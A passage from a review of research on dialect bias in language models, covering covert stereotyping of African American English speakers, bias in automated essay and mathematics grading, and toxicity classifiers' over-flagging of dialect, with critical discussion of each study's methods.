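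DIF can't reveal a bias that the judge shares with the human raters. Assuncao's design partly addresses this by adding matched pairs as a second test. Under the design, no one can certify a judge as fair on the basis of synthetic pairs or without human labels. The design is a proposal and has no track record yet. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch measurement, a related tool from testing that can estimate a rater's strictness separately from the quality of the work.

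A DIF result also doesn't prove unfairness. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics questions written for state tests. Many of the words they linked to DIF came from minor topics that the test designers included on purpose. Similarly, an LLM judge whose rubric includes SAE spelling could show DIF against AAE writers if the human ratings covered only the argument.

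## Do models judge speakers by their dialect?

People who hear a stigmatized dialect often draw conclusions about the speaker's intelligence, honesty and job prospects. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learned to do the same. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most later work on the question builds on this study.

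### From tweets to adjectives

After a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Hofmann and colleagues recorded the probabilities of 37 adjectives, including "lazy", "brilliant" and "loud", and calculated an association score for each, which Kondapally and colleagues later adapted into their Q:

q(adjective) = average over pairs of log [P(adjective after the AAE tweet) / P(adjective after the SAE tweet)]

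A score above zero means the model associates the word more with AAE. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't depend on how common the word is in general, but a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 20% to 40%. The scores therefore show which words gain the most probability from AAE, not which words the model is most likely to produce.

The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which American students picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. GPT-4's top five for AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 shared the same top five: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people, including in 1933. That comparison is loose,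 because the students described a group the researchers had named, while the models' words come from a ratio of probabilities for two tweets. The models' words are still very negative without the comparison.

The results were quite different when the prompt named the group. For prompts such as "A person who is black tends to be", GPT-4's top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call this the overt test. They call the test with tweets the covert one, because only dialect markers hint at the speaker's group.

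### Jobs and trials

The same method can test decisions about jobs, with 84 occupations in place of the adjectives. The average score was −0.046, so a typical job was roughly 4% to 5% less likely after an AAE tweet than after an SAE one. Psychologist, professor and economist were most strongly associated with SAE, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian were associated with AAE. Among the 65 occupations with a prestige rating, those more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige. The paper reports this trend for every model, but for GPT-3.5 it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

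In the criminal-justice task, the prompt described someone as accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as that person's statement, and ended with "He should be". The team compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for the model's probabilities without a tweet. The models chose "convicted" in 68.7% of AAE cases and 62.1% of SAE cases. For GPT-4 the gap was much larger, 49.8% against 35.3%. In a second version, the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence for first-degree murder, and the models chose death in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases.

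Not every model followed the pattern. T5 showed no overall difference in death sentences between the dialects, and two of the 12 versions, T5 base and RoBERTa base, chose death significantly more often for SAE (16.5% against 11.1% for T5 base, 28.8% against 24.6% for RoBERTa base). The tweets also had nothing to do with any crime, and a model that must choose without evidence may rely on whatever is in the prompt. The effect of dialect could shrink if the model also had a case file. The task therefore shows that dialect can change a model's decision, but not how often it would in a real court.

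### AAE, or any unusual text?

An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports several checks on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The checks measure stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives that the 1933 students applied to African Americans minus the average score of the other adjectives.

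AAE tweets scored 0.097. SAE tweets corrupted with random changes to letters and words scored 0.048, though they were much harder for the models to predict. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect. "Finna", an AAE word for "about to", scored 0.070, about twice as high as the Southern "fixin to". In a separate comparison, Appalachian English, which is spoken in a mostly white region, scored about half as high as AAE, and Indian English had no significant effect.

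The team concludes that neither a general dislike of dialect nor a dislike of errors explains the result. That seems right, but random errors still produced half the effect. They attribute this to random changes sometimes imitating AAE, for instance by deleting "is". The comparison with other dialects is also less informative than it looks, because the measure covers only stereotypes about African Americans. It would miss a model that attached different insults to speakers of Indian English.

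### Did human feedback help?

Hofmann and colleagues tested how training on people's preferences (human feedback) affects this bias by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without such feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5. They rated each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very unfavorable) to 2 (very favorable). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 in the overt test but did not change significantly in the covert test (−1.15 to −1.03).

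The gap between overt and covert bias widened because the overt answers improved, not because the covert ones got clearly worse. This makes sense if the people giving feedback noticed insults about Black people but rarely saw paired examples in two dialects. But one pair of models is weak evidence about human feedback in general, and the two may have differed in other ways.

### Newer models

All of these models are now obsolete. The most recent, GPT-4, was a version from June 2023. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 self-introductions and 20 messages in both varieties and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for SAE:

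| Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |

A gap of −0.305 means that out of 100 questions about whether the writer was hireable, the models answered "yes" about 30 fewer times for AAE. The gaps for professional tone and education were significant in every model, but the gap for anger was significant in only nine.

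The problem clearly persisted after GPT-4. Törnberg counted answers, while Hofmann and colleagues compared probabilities, so it is impossible to tell whether the problem has grown or shrunk. Törnberg's sample of texts is also small, and he added AAE features systematically from a list, so the texts may contain more of them than a real self-introduction would. Developers have released newer models since these 19.

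### Rating tweets alone and side by side

Kondapally and colleagues asked models to compare the AAE and SAE versions of a text, which none of the tests above did. They used the 2,019 tweet pairs of Groenwold and colleagues and tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. Each model rated the tweets alone and side by side, with and without a label naming the dialect. It scored them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits that form six pairs of opposites: intelligence and stupidity, calmness and aggression, sophistication and unsophistication, politeness and rudeness, articulation and incoherence, and determination and laziness.

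The models favoured SAE on every trait when they rated unlabelled tweets alone. The effects were mostly small to moderate. Articulation had some of the largest, with a Cohen's d of about 0.59 to 0.69 across the three models, while the effect for determination was below 0.2 in all of them.

When the models rated SAE and AAE tweets side by side, the gaps mostly grew. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about 52% on average. It gave the SAE tweets an average of 3.31 for articulation and the AAE tweets 1.83, a difference of almost 1.5 points on a scale that spans four. The increase was less uniform for GPT-4.0-mini. In the published averages, it rated SAE tweets as more incoherent than AAE tweets (2.80 against 2.22), but this contradicts the paper's text and may be a misprint.

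In two other LLaMA models, the bias ran in the same direction, but putting unlabelled tweets side by side didn't consistently amplify it. So the amplification isn't consistent across language models, or even within the LLaMA family.

It is plausible that comparison does this, since a request for two sets of scores may encourage a model to find a difference. But the two arrangements differed in other ways too:

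- The prompt for single tweets asked about "this content", while the side-by-side prompt asked for scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2". Some of the increase might come from rating people instead of texts.
- The labelled side-by-side prompt put the SAE tweet first, and the paper mentions no test with the order reversed. Models can favor a text because of its position.
- LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to rate about 40% of the single tweets but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets.

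Kondapally and colleagues compare the side-by-side arrangement to ranking job candidates. But real candidates don't submit the same message in two dialects. Differences in content would give the model something else to compare, which might weaken the effect of dialect. The experiment did not test this.

### Does naming the group soften the judgment or harden it?

Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave much more favorable judgments when the prompt named Black people. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made judgments less favorable, and they present this as contradicting the earlier result. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) supports Kondapally and colleagues' finding. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues described two writers to ten models, either by label ("Writes in Alemannic German dialect")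 or by showing a passage from each, and the labels produced more bias than the passages.

The disagreement looks smaller once the treatments are laid out:

| Study | What the prompt names | Dialect text shown? | Result, compared with unlabelled dialect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race | No | Much more favorable |
| Kondapally and colleagues, tweets alone | Dialect | Yes | Less bias in two of three models |
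| Kondapally and colleagues, side by side | Dialect | Yes | More bias in two of three models |
| Bui and colleagues, side by side | Dialect | No | More bias |

The overt test in the *Nature* study contained no tweets, so it can't show that adding a racial label to an AAE tweet would soften the judgment of that tweet. It shows only that models produce favorable words about Black people in the abstract. Dialect labels made judgments harsher only when models compared two writers. With single tweets, the label reduced the bias of LLaMA-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, which is closer to what Hofmann and colleagues found. Kondapally and colleagues' claim that labels intensify bias "across all models and traits" overstates their results.

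A dialect label and a racial label probably affect models differently. Developers have worked hard to stop models insulting Black people, and the word "black" is an obvious trigger for that training. "AAVE", the label in the tweet experiment, is a technical term that may not trigger it. The experiment's other label, "Standard American English", contains the word "standard", which practically tells a model the conventional answer when it is asked which tweet is more sophisticated. But a label could also help by signalling that an unfamiliar form belongs to a regular grammar and isn't a mistake.

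Törnberg's results suggest that first names, a third way to signal race, affect models differently from the other two. In otherwise identical short biographies, Black names made all 19 models slightly more likely to call the person hireable (by 0.031 on average), whereas African American English (AAE) made them much less likely to do so. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected for names because an auditor can easily swap one name for another. Any such correction was narrow, since 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. A company that tested its hiring tool only by swapping names could conclude that the tool slightly favored Black applicants and miss a much larger penalty for AAE.

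No one has yet run the fairly simple experiment of showing models the same tweet with no label, a dialect label, a racial label and both labels, alone and side by side. Until someone does, both findings can be true: naming a race makes models describe it more politely, and naming a dialect makes them more likely to rank it below standard English.

### Does prestige explain the pattern?

Models may mark AAE down because Americans associate it with Black people, or because they penalize any variety with low social status. German is a useful test because its regional dialects signal region and class more than race. Those dialects should do better than AAE if the first explanation is right, but models should penalize them too if the second is.

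Bui and colleagues took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Encyclopedia articles contain little slang or swearing, which removes one of the main problems with tweets. In one task, the model divided ten adjectives between the two writers. The bias score is

bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the dialect stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

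If four of the five adjectives given to each writer fit, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Assigning the adjectives at random gives an average score of zero. In another task, the model made decisions about the writers, for example which one should visit a stall hiring farmworkers and which one should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists.

All ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, showed significant bias in both tasks. Llama-3.1 70B, for example, consistently gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education. So a dialect doesn't have to signal race for models to penalize its speakers. The scores may overstate how strong the preference is, because the models had to make one of the writers the farmworker, and a slight lean in every case would produce the maximum score.

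In surveys, Germans describe dialect speakers as friendly, but in the adjective task the models linked dialect with unfriendliness. This looks more like a general tendency to pair dialect with negative words than a learned stereotype. In the decision task, however, the models linked dialect with friendliness, as people do.

Low-prestige varieties are usually also rare in training data, and the German study can't separate the effects of prestige and rarity. Neither can Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, but their Arabic results offer a clue. They compared Cairene, the prestigious Arabic of educated people in Cairo, with Sa'idi, which Egyptians stereotype as rural and uneducated. For each Sa'idi sentence, they made a Cairene version, usually by changing one feature, and another version with a meaningless form in the same place. Four of the five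 models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, did so about 50% of the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one in about 90% of cases, so the models didn't treat Sa'idi as gibberish.

Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, has more prestige than any Egyptian dialect, and four models preferred it to Egyptian Arabic. The exception was NileChat-4B, which its developers had trained further on Egyptian text. If more training on a dialect can reverse a preference for the more prestigious variety, the amount of training data probably matters more here than prestige. Prestige could still affect how much data there is, since speakers of stigmatized dialects may avoid writing them online.

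However, a sentence's probability isn't a judgment of its writer, and the effect on answers to exam questions was much smaller. With one Sa'idi feature, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.7 points in eight of nine comparisons and rose by 0.09 in the other. Eida and colleagues also report that when NileChat-4B answered a question correctly in Cairene, it got the Sa'idi version wrong about a third of the time. The rate was about the same in the other direction, so most of those errors reflect unstable answering rather than a penalty for Sa'idi.

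The German results show that race is not the full explanation, and the Arabic results suggest that familiarity is part of it. A variety that is prestigious but rare in training data would be a better test than either.

### The text or the speaker?

A model that rates a tweet as inarticulate may be describing the tweet rather than the person, which is a serious objection to the side-by-side study. Its prompts are about content, and the traits with the largest gaps are mostly about language. In one pair, the AAE tweet begins "He up stairs right now and I'm down here getting ready", and the SAE version changes little except grammar, spelling and punctuation. The model gave both versions the same scores for intelligence, politeness and determination, but it scored the AAE version 5 for incoherence and 2 for articulation, compared with 2 and 4 for the SAE version. The rewriters had tidied the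 SAE tweets, so some of this difference may reflect punctuation.

Calling a sentence "incoherent" isn't neutral when any speaker of African American English (AAE) would understand it. The gaps also extend to traits that have little to do with form. In DeepSeek-V3's side-by-side scores, AAE tweets were 1.48 points lower on articulation, but they were also 0.59 lower on intelligence and 0.90 higher on laziness, even though dropping "is" doesn't make a message lazier. LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusals often cited rules against profiling people, which suggests that it didn't treat the task as being only about text.

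The objection is much weaker against the other studies. Hofmann and colleagues asked about "a person who says" something, Bui and colleagues asked about two writers, and Törnberg asked whether the speaker was educated and hireable.

Another defense is that the model is only predicting what people would think. This is nearly true by definition for GPT-2, which continues text. It gives "lazy" a higher probability after AAE if the word would be more likely there in its training text. A model that says an AAE introduction doesn't sound professional may likewise be predicting an American employer's reaction quite accurately. That prediction would be useful to someone studying employers, but it would reproduce the prejudice in a hiring tool, where the employer wants to know whether the applicant can do the job.

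## Do automated graders mark dialect down?

Examiners marked AAE down long before schools had language models, so an automated grader could be biased against it and still be fairer than the examiner it replaces. The evidence on graders is less clear than the evidence on judgments of speakers. A careful test on real student answers in mathematics found no penalty, and most of the essay studies varied something other than dialect.

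### How human graders treat AAE

In 2012, students at Georgia's public universities had to pass a one-hour essay exam to continue their studies. For *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) took three old exam essays (a fail, a pass and a high pass), corrected the surface errors and made three versions of each. One version had eight features of AAE, such as "There be many reasons". Another had eight errors typical of people learning English as a second language, such as "You should this time use wisely". The third had eight errors that SAE speakers make, such as comma splices and misspellings. The exam's administrator added all nine essays to the normal online marking, so the raters didn't know they were in a study. The study produced 358 usable ratings.

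The paper reports odds ratios, where the odds of failing are the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. For the strongest essay, the odds of failing were 9.1 times as high with AAE features as with SAE errors, and 4.2 times as high as with second-language errors. For the middling essay, the ratios were 6.1 and 7.6. The paper describes these ratios as "times as likely", which overstates the differences. If 10% of raters failed the SAE version of an essay, an odds ratio of 9.1 would mean about 50% failed the AAE version, or five times as many.

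Even for the strongest essay with African American English features, the odds of failing were about five times as high as for the middling essay with second-language errors.

The exam tested formal writing, so raters had some reason to deduct marks for nonstandard grammar, but that doesn't explain why they penalized eight AAE features so much more than eight errors of another kind. The AAE features may have been more serious, since "hisself" stands out more than a misplaced comma. This is a fair objection to the comparison with SAE errors, but a weaker one to the comparison with second-language errors, which included missing words and scrambled word order. Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that raters excuse learners but expect native speakers to know better. The study's main weakness is that it used only one essay at each level.

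### GPT-4 on the same kind of essay

Ocumpaugh and colleagues later gave GPT-4 essays manipulated in a similar way. According to a summary by Siedahmed and colleagues, a team that includes Ocumpaugh, GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than people's, but its feedback was poor. It misidentified parts of speech, so it could criticize a sentence in AAE without correctly identifying what was unusual about it.

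Some of this depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, GPT-4 consistently scored bad essays below good essays with AAE features, whereas human graders in earlier work had penalized AAE features more heavily than bad writing. Lower temperatures didn't help it identify parts of speech, though. Its feedback was better at higher temperatures but still harsher on sentences with AAE features. The bias shrank but didn't disappear when the prompt described the features and asked GPT-4 to treat the students as if a teacher had told them to write in their own voice.

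Later in the same paper, Siedahmed and colleagues write that GPT reacted more strongly to AAE than to a bad essay, which is the reverse of the low-temperature result. The later statement may refer to feedback or to other settings. Either way, "slightly less biased than people" is weak praise given how Georgia's raters behaved, and it applies to a model that is now obsolete.

### Mathematics answers

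Graders have less reason to penalize dialect in mathematics, where grammar isn't part of the skill being tested. Siedahmed and colleagues searched ASSISTments answers for phrases likely to contain features of African American English (AAE), such as "you is". The platform doesn't record students' race, so they used schools with many Black students. One team member checked 581 candidates by hand and kept 394, from 75 schools mostly in the South.

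The answers covered four features:

- 139 had "done" for "did", as in "He done more than Andre".
- 106 had subject and verb agreement that differs from SAE, as in "they is".
- 97 had negative concord.
- 52 had habitual "be", which is the feature most specific to AAE of the four.

The same person then made a copy of each answer and standardized only the feature that had put it in the sample. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4, once with a prompt that didn't mention dialect and once with a prompt that did. Temperature made no significant difference, so the main results use a single setting, 0.5:

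| Prompt | Average score, original answer | Average score, one feature standardized |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of dialect | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| AAE features described, with an instruction not to penalize them | 1.70 | 1.67 |

Neither prompt produced a significant difference in scores. With the first prompt, the original answers scored about 0.02 points lower (95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher). With the second, they scored 0.03 points higher (from 0.09 lower to 0.16 higher).

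This null result makes an average penalty of more than about 0.13 points for one feature unlikely, so the loss of 0.2 points per problem that the team worried about probably doesn't come from a single "you is". A smaller loss is still possible, and 0.13 points on each of 25 problems would add up to 3.25 points out of a hundred. The published interval may overstate the uncertainty. It is about as wide as it would be for two unrelated groups of 394 answers, but the two versions of each answer are nearly identical, so a paired analysis should give a narrower interval.

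But the result is weak evidence about dialect as a whole, because most of the edited answers kept other nonstandard features. For example, "Its N because you is talking bout answers" became "Its N because you are talking bout answers". If GPT-4o had taken a mark off for "bout" and the missing apostrophe, both versions would have lost it. Siedahmed and colleagues acknowledge that fully standardized copies might have produced a significant difference.

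The low scores also left little room for a penalty. The average was below 1.4, and the rubric reserved zero for students who didn't try. Many answers had probably already received the lowest mark available for a real attempt, so GPT-4o couldn't have marked them down for grammar without ignoring the rubric. Good answers would be a better test because their scores have room to fall.

At least one edit also changed the mathematics. "No one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars" became "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", which is nearly the opposite of what the student meant. The paper reports only averages, so gains and losses for individual students could have canceled out.

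The choice of prompt mattered much more than the edit. When GPT-4o received the prompt about AAE, scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the edited ones. Siedahmed and colleagues treat this partly as evidence that the first prompt had allowed a dialect penalty. However, the first prompt also required correct work "with complete explanation or justification" for a 4, while the second required only complete and correct work. Middle school students often explain very little, so this change could have raised scores by itself.

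The original answers' scores rose by 0.08 points more than the edited answers' scores, or 2% of the scale. (The paper says 3% because of an arithmetic error.) This difference is better evidence of a penalty, since both sets of answers were graded with the same two prompts. The gaps between original and edited answers imply an even smaller difference, 0.05 points. If the first prompt did allow a penalty for the one feature that the team edited, the penalty was very small.

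Some automated graders are less likely to mark dialect down because they check for specific ideas instead of scoring overall quality. PyrEval, which scores science writing, represents an essay's content as vectors and checks for six ideas, such as the law of conservation of energy. In *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025) tested it on essays about roller coasters by 307 eighth-graders and found no penalty for nonstandard grammar, such as "the kinetic energy begin to increase". A scorer like this could still miss an idea if it misread the sentence. It also couldn't replace an essay grader, because finding six known ideas is much easier than judging an argument.

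Kim, Passonneau and colleagues cite two studies of other automated scorers. One found small but significant bias when it compared scores by race, sex and family income. In the other, the automated scorers closely matched human graders but scored English learners more harshly, as the human graders had.

### Casual and "non-native" essays

The largest penalties come from a study of style. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then altered each answer in three ways, which gave 180 altered answers, and had two open models score everything from 1 to 10. The prompt told the models not to penalize grammar, spelling, style, informal language or nonstandard English. Essays still lost points:

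| Change to the essay | Points lost, LLaMA 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant and consistent. LLaMA, for example, took about two points off almost every informal essay. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded non-native phrasing in mathematics. With that many comparisons, this result may be due to chance.

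None of the three changes is a dialect. The informal versions were chatty rather than regional, and the "non-native phrasing" mixed misused articles, odd prepositions and literal translations from several languages. One example, "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8", resembles Indian English, but the team wrote it to imitate learners in general. The results therefore can't show how either model would grade an essay in AAE or Indian English, though they show that changing an essay's surface language can move its score far more than GPT-4o's scores moved in the mathematics study.

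The paper comes close to concluding that models grade mathematics fairly and essays unfairly, but its mathematics answers were a limited test. The team wrote them to be correct, and both models gave almost all of them near-perfect scores. An answer with a half-finished explanation would leave more to the grader's judgment. A difference between the subjects is still plausible, because a model can check that x = 4 whatever words surround it, whereas it has to judge an essay's argument through its wording.

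In the essay result, the human scores belonged to the questions, and nobody separately scored the altered essays. Turning a formal argument into chat can easily remove a qualification or blur a link between two claims, so a person who ignored style might also have marked some of the casual essays lower. Without human scores for the altered essays, it isn't clear how much of the 1.90 points is bias.

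Instructions to ignore style didn't eliminate the penalty. The team also concludes that these instructions failed, but every prompt contained them, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would have been larger without them.

### Comparing groups of real writers

Real essays avoid the problems of artificial edits, but their writers differ in more than language. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, researchers at the testing organization ETS, had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report, which covers education, described their results in 2024. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, while human graders gave 3.7. GPT-4o scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human graders did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower.

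Black students' scores did not drop further than white students' scores. A larger drop would be expected if many of the Black students had used AAE and GPT-4o penalized it much more than people do. The lack of one is only weak evidence that GPT-4o is fair to AAE writers, because many Black students write school essays in SAE and the human graders may have had the same bias.

The extra loss for Asian American students could be partly a side effect of how rarely GPT-4o gave top marks. It gave three 6s, while the human graders gave 732. Asian American students had the highest human scores, so a shortage of top marks would tend to lower their scores the most. Comparing only essays with the same human score, as a DIF analysis does, would show how much of the extra loss remained.

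Telling a model the student's race has a different effect. The Learning Agency's *The linguistic biases in personalized automated writing feedback* describes an experiment in which four models gave feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays, first with no information about the student and then with a description. All four models gave more praise to essays labelled as the work of Black students, according to JBHE's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*. The essays didn't change, so dialect doesn't explain the difference. The result fits the earlier finding that models describe Black people more favorably when a prompt names the group. The extra praise doesn't necessarily benefit students, because those who get less criticism have less guidance on how to improve.

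### First languages and coarse bands

The biggest comparison of this kind concerns second-language writers. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, further trained on 480 human-scored essays. It graded 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data give only a band for each human score: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model's score fell in the same band 78% of the time.

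Within every band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, and it was wider for medium-band essays (0.33) and high-band ones (0.30). The model kept 86% of the German speakers' essays that human raters had placed in the high band, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'. It moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays to a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

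The amount of training data from each group doesn't explain the pattern. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers below their band's average and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed also cites a study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human raters, especially with German speakers, so the effect probably isn't unique to one model.

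This may not be bias, because the high band includes both essays scored 4 and essays scored 5. Human raters put 43% of the European group's essays in that band but only 22% of the East Asian group's, so the European essays in it were probably closer to 5 on average. If so, the model was right to score them higher. Gayed acknowledges that the data can't rule this out.

Human scores could differ between regional groups even within a band, and a rough calculation gives some idea of how much. It assumes that each group's human scores follow a bell curve that matches the group's published share of essays in each band. The European group would then average about 0.1 points more than the East Asian group within the medium band, between 0.1 and 0.2 more within the high band, and almost the same within the low band. The model's gaps were larger in all three bands, most clearly in the low band, where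 its gap was 0.21 and the estimated human gap is close to zero.

Noise in the human ratings would account for some of the rest. If a group usually writes well, a low-band essay from that group is more likely to have been rated too harshly, and another grader would tend to score it higher. Real differences in quality probably explain part of the gap, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it. The exact human scores, or new ratings of a sample of the essays, would settle the question.

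### Indian and Nigerian English

Gayed's data also provide limited evidence about Indian English, because the 11 languages include Hindi and Telugu. Compared with other essays in the same band, Hindi speakers' essays scored 0.29 standard deviations above average and Telugu speakers' essays 0.10 below. A strong general penalty for Indian English should have lowered both groups' scores. But human raters put 58% of the Hindi speakers' essays in the high band and only 32% of the Telugu speakers', so the problem with coarse bands applies here too. The analysis also didn't identify which essays contained features of Indian English. None of the 11 languages is Nigerian.

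A direct test would give a grader the same essay in SAE and in Indian or Nigerian English. None of the studies above did this, so they don't show whether automated graders penalize either variety. The test should also include human graders who know the variety, because an American teacher might count "we discussed about her proposal" as an error when a Nigerian teacher wouldn't. *Comparative analysis of AI models and human judgments* (Beckman, Passonneau and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar plan to collect writing from students who use English differently from their American peers, and to involve faculty from the same cultural and linguistic background.

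### AI-text detectors

Some schools also use software to judge whether a student or an AI wrote an essay. The best-known evidence of bias in these detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays, and on average the detectors flagged about 61% as AI-generated. The detectors made far fewer such errors on essays by American eighth-graders. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%, so the writers' limited vocabulary probably caused many of the false flags.

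Many detectors of that period treated predictable text as a sign of AI, and people with a small vocabulary tend to write predictable sentences. The result may not hold for newer detectors, and it concerns English learners rather than speakers of an established dialect. AAE is usually harder for language models to predict than SAE, so a detector that relied on predictability might flag an essay in AAE less often than the same essay in SAE.

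## Do moderation and safety filters misread dialect?

A content filter can remove a harmless post or let a harmful one through. In 2019, two research teams found that classifiers flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) far more often than other tweets. The usual summary since then has been that filters over-flag AAE, but not all newer systems fit that description.

### The 2019 classifiers

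Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They used the statistical model behind TwitterAAE to sort the tweets into AAE and white-aligned English. Among tweets that workers had not labelled offensive in the first collection (about 25,000 tweets), the classifier called 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. In the second collection (about 100,000 tweets), the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

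The problem did not show up in the first classifier's accuracy, which was higher for the AAE tweets (94.3%) than for the white-aligned ones (87.5%). Most of the AAE tweets in the collection were labelled "offensive", partly because its creators had found their tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech lexicon. A classifier that called nearly every AAE tweet offensive would therefore have agreed with most of the labels. This classifier was more likely to flag AAE tweets whatever their label, so it also missed fewer of those labelled offensive or hateful. It called 1.1% of them harmless, against 7.9% of the white-aligned ones.

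The labels may have been wrong too, in which case 46.3% is probably an underestimate. To test how much labels depend on what annotators know, Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect and presented it as a clue to the author's race, the share fell to 33.1%. On a scale where "no" is 0, "maybe" is 0.5 and "yes" is 1, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44.

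The team acknowledges that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The dialect information also made no significant difference to whether workers themselves found the tweets offensive. So the experiment shows that the labels depend on more than the text, but it doesn't establish which set is right.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five datasets, using only words and short phrases as features. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users who mostly wrote in Black-aligned or white-aligned language. In 9 of 11 comparisons, the classifiers gave Black-aligned tweets the negative label more often. One classifier labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. One comparison showed no difference, and in the remaining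 one, a classifier labelled white-aligned tweets racist about twice as often, though it rarely used that label for either group.

Nobody had labelled the tweets in that test, so these gaps aren't differences in error rates. Some of the Black-aligned tweets may have been more offensive by the datasets' standards, and they did contain more of the words that trigger classifiers. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of them, compared with 0.15% of the white-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same slur, the gap usually shrank but didn't disappear.

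Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. The paper also reports false positive rates, but it calculates them by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can just mean "him". But Perspective API, a toxicity filter from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, according to Sap and colleagues.

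### From classifiers to written policies

Perspective API is being phased out. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes a shift to language models that apply a moderation policy written in ordinary English. Some are guard models, which developers train specifically to check text for harm. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text and returns the probability that the text breaks the policy. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and picks from 14 hazard categories. OpenAI's moderation service gives separate scores for categories such as hate and harassment. A platform can also write its own policy into a prompt for a general-purpose model.

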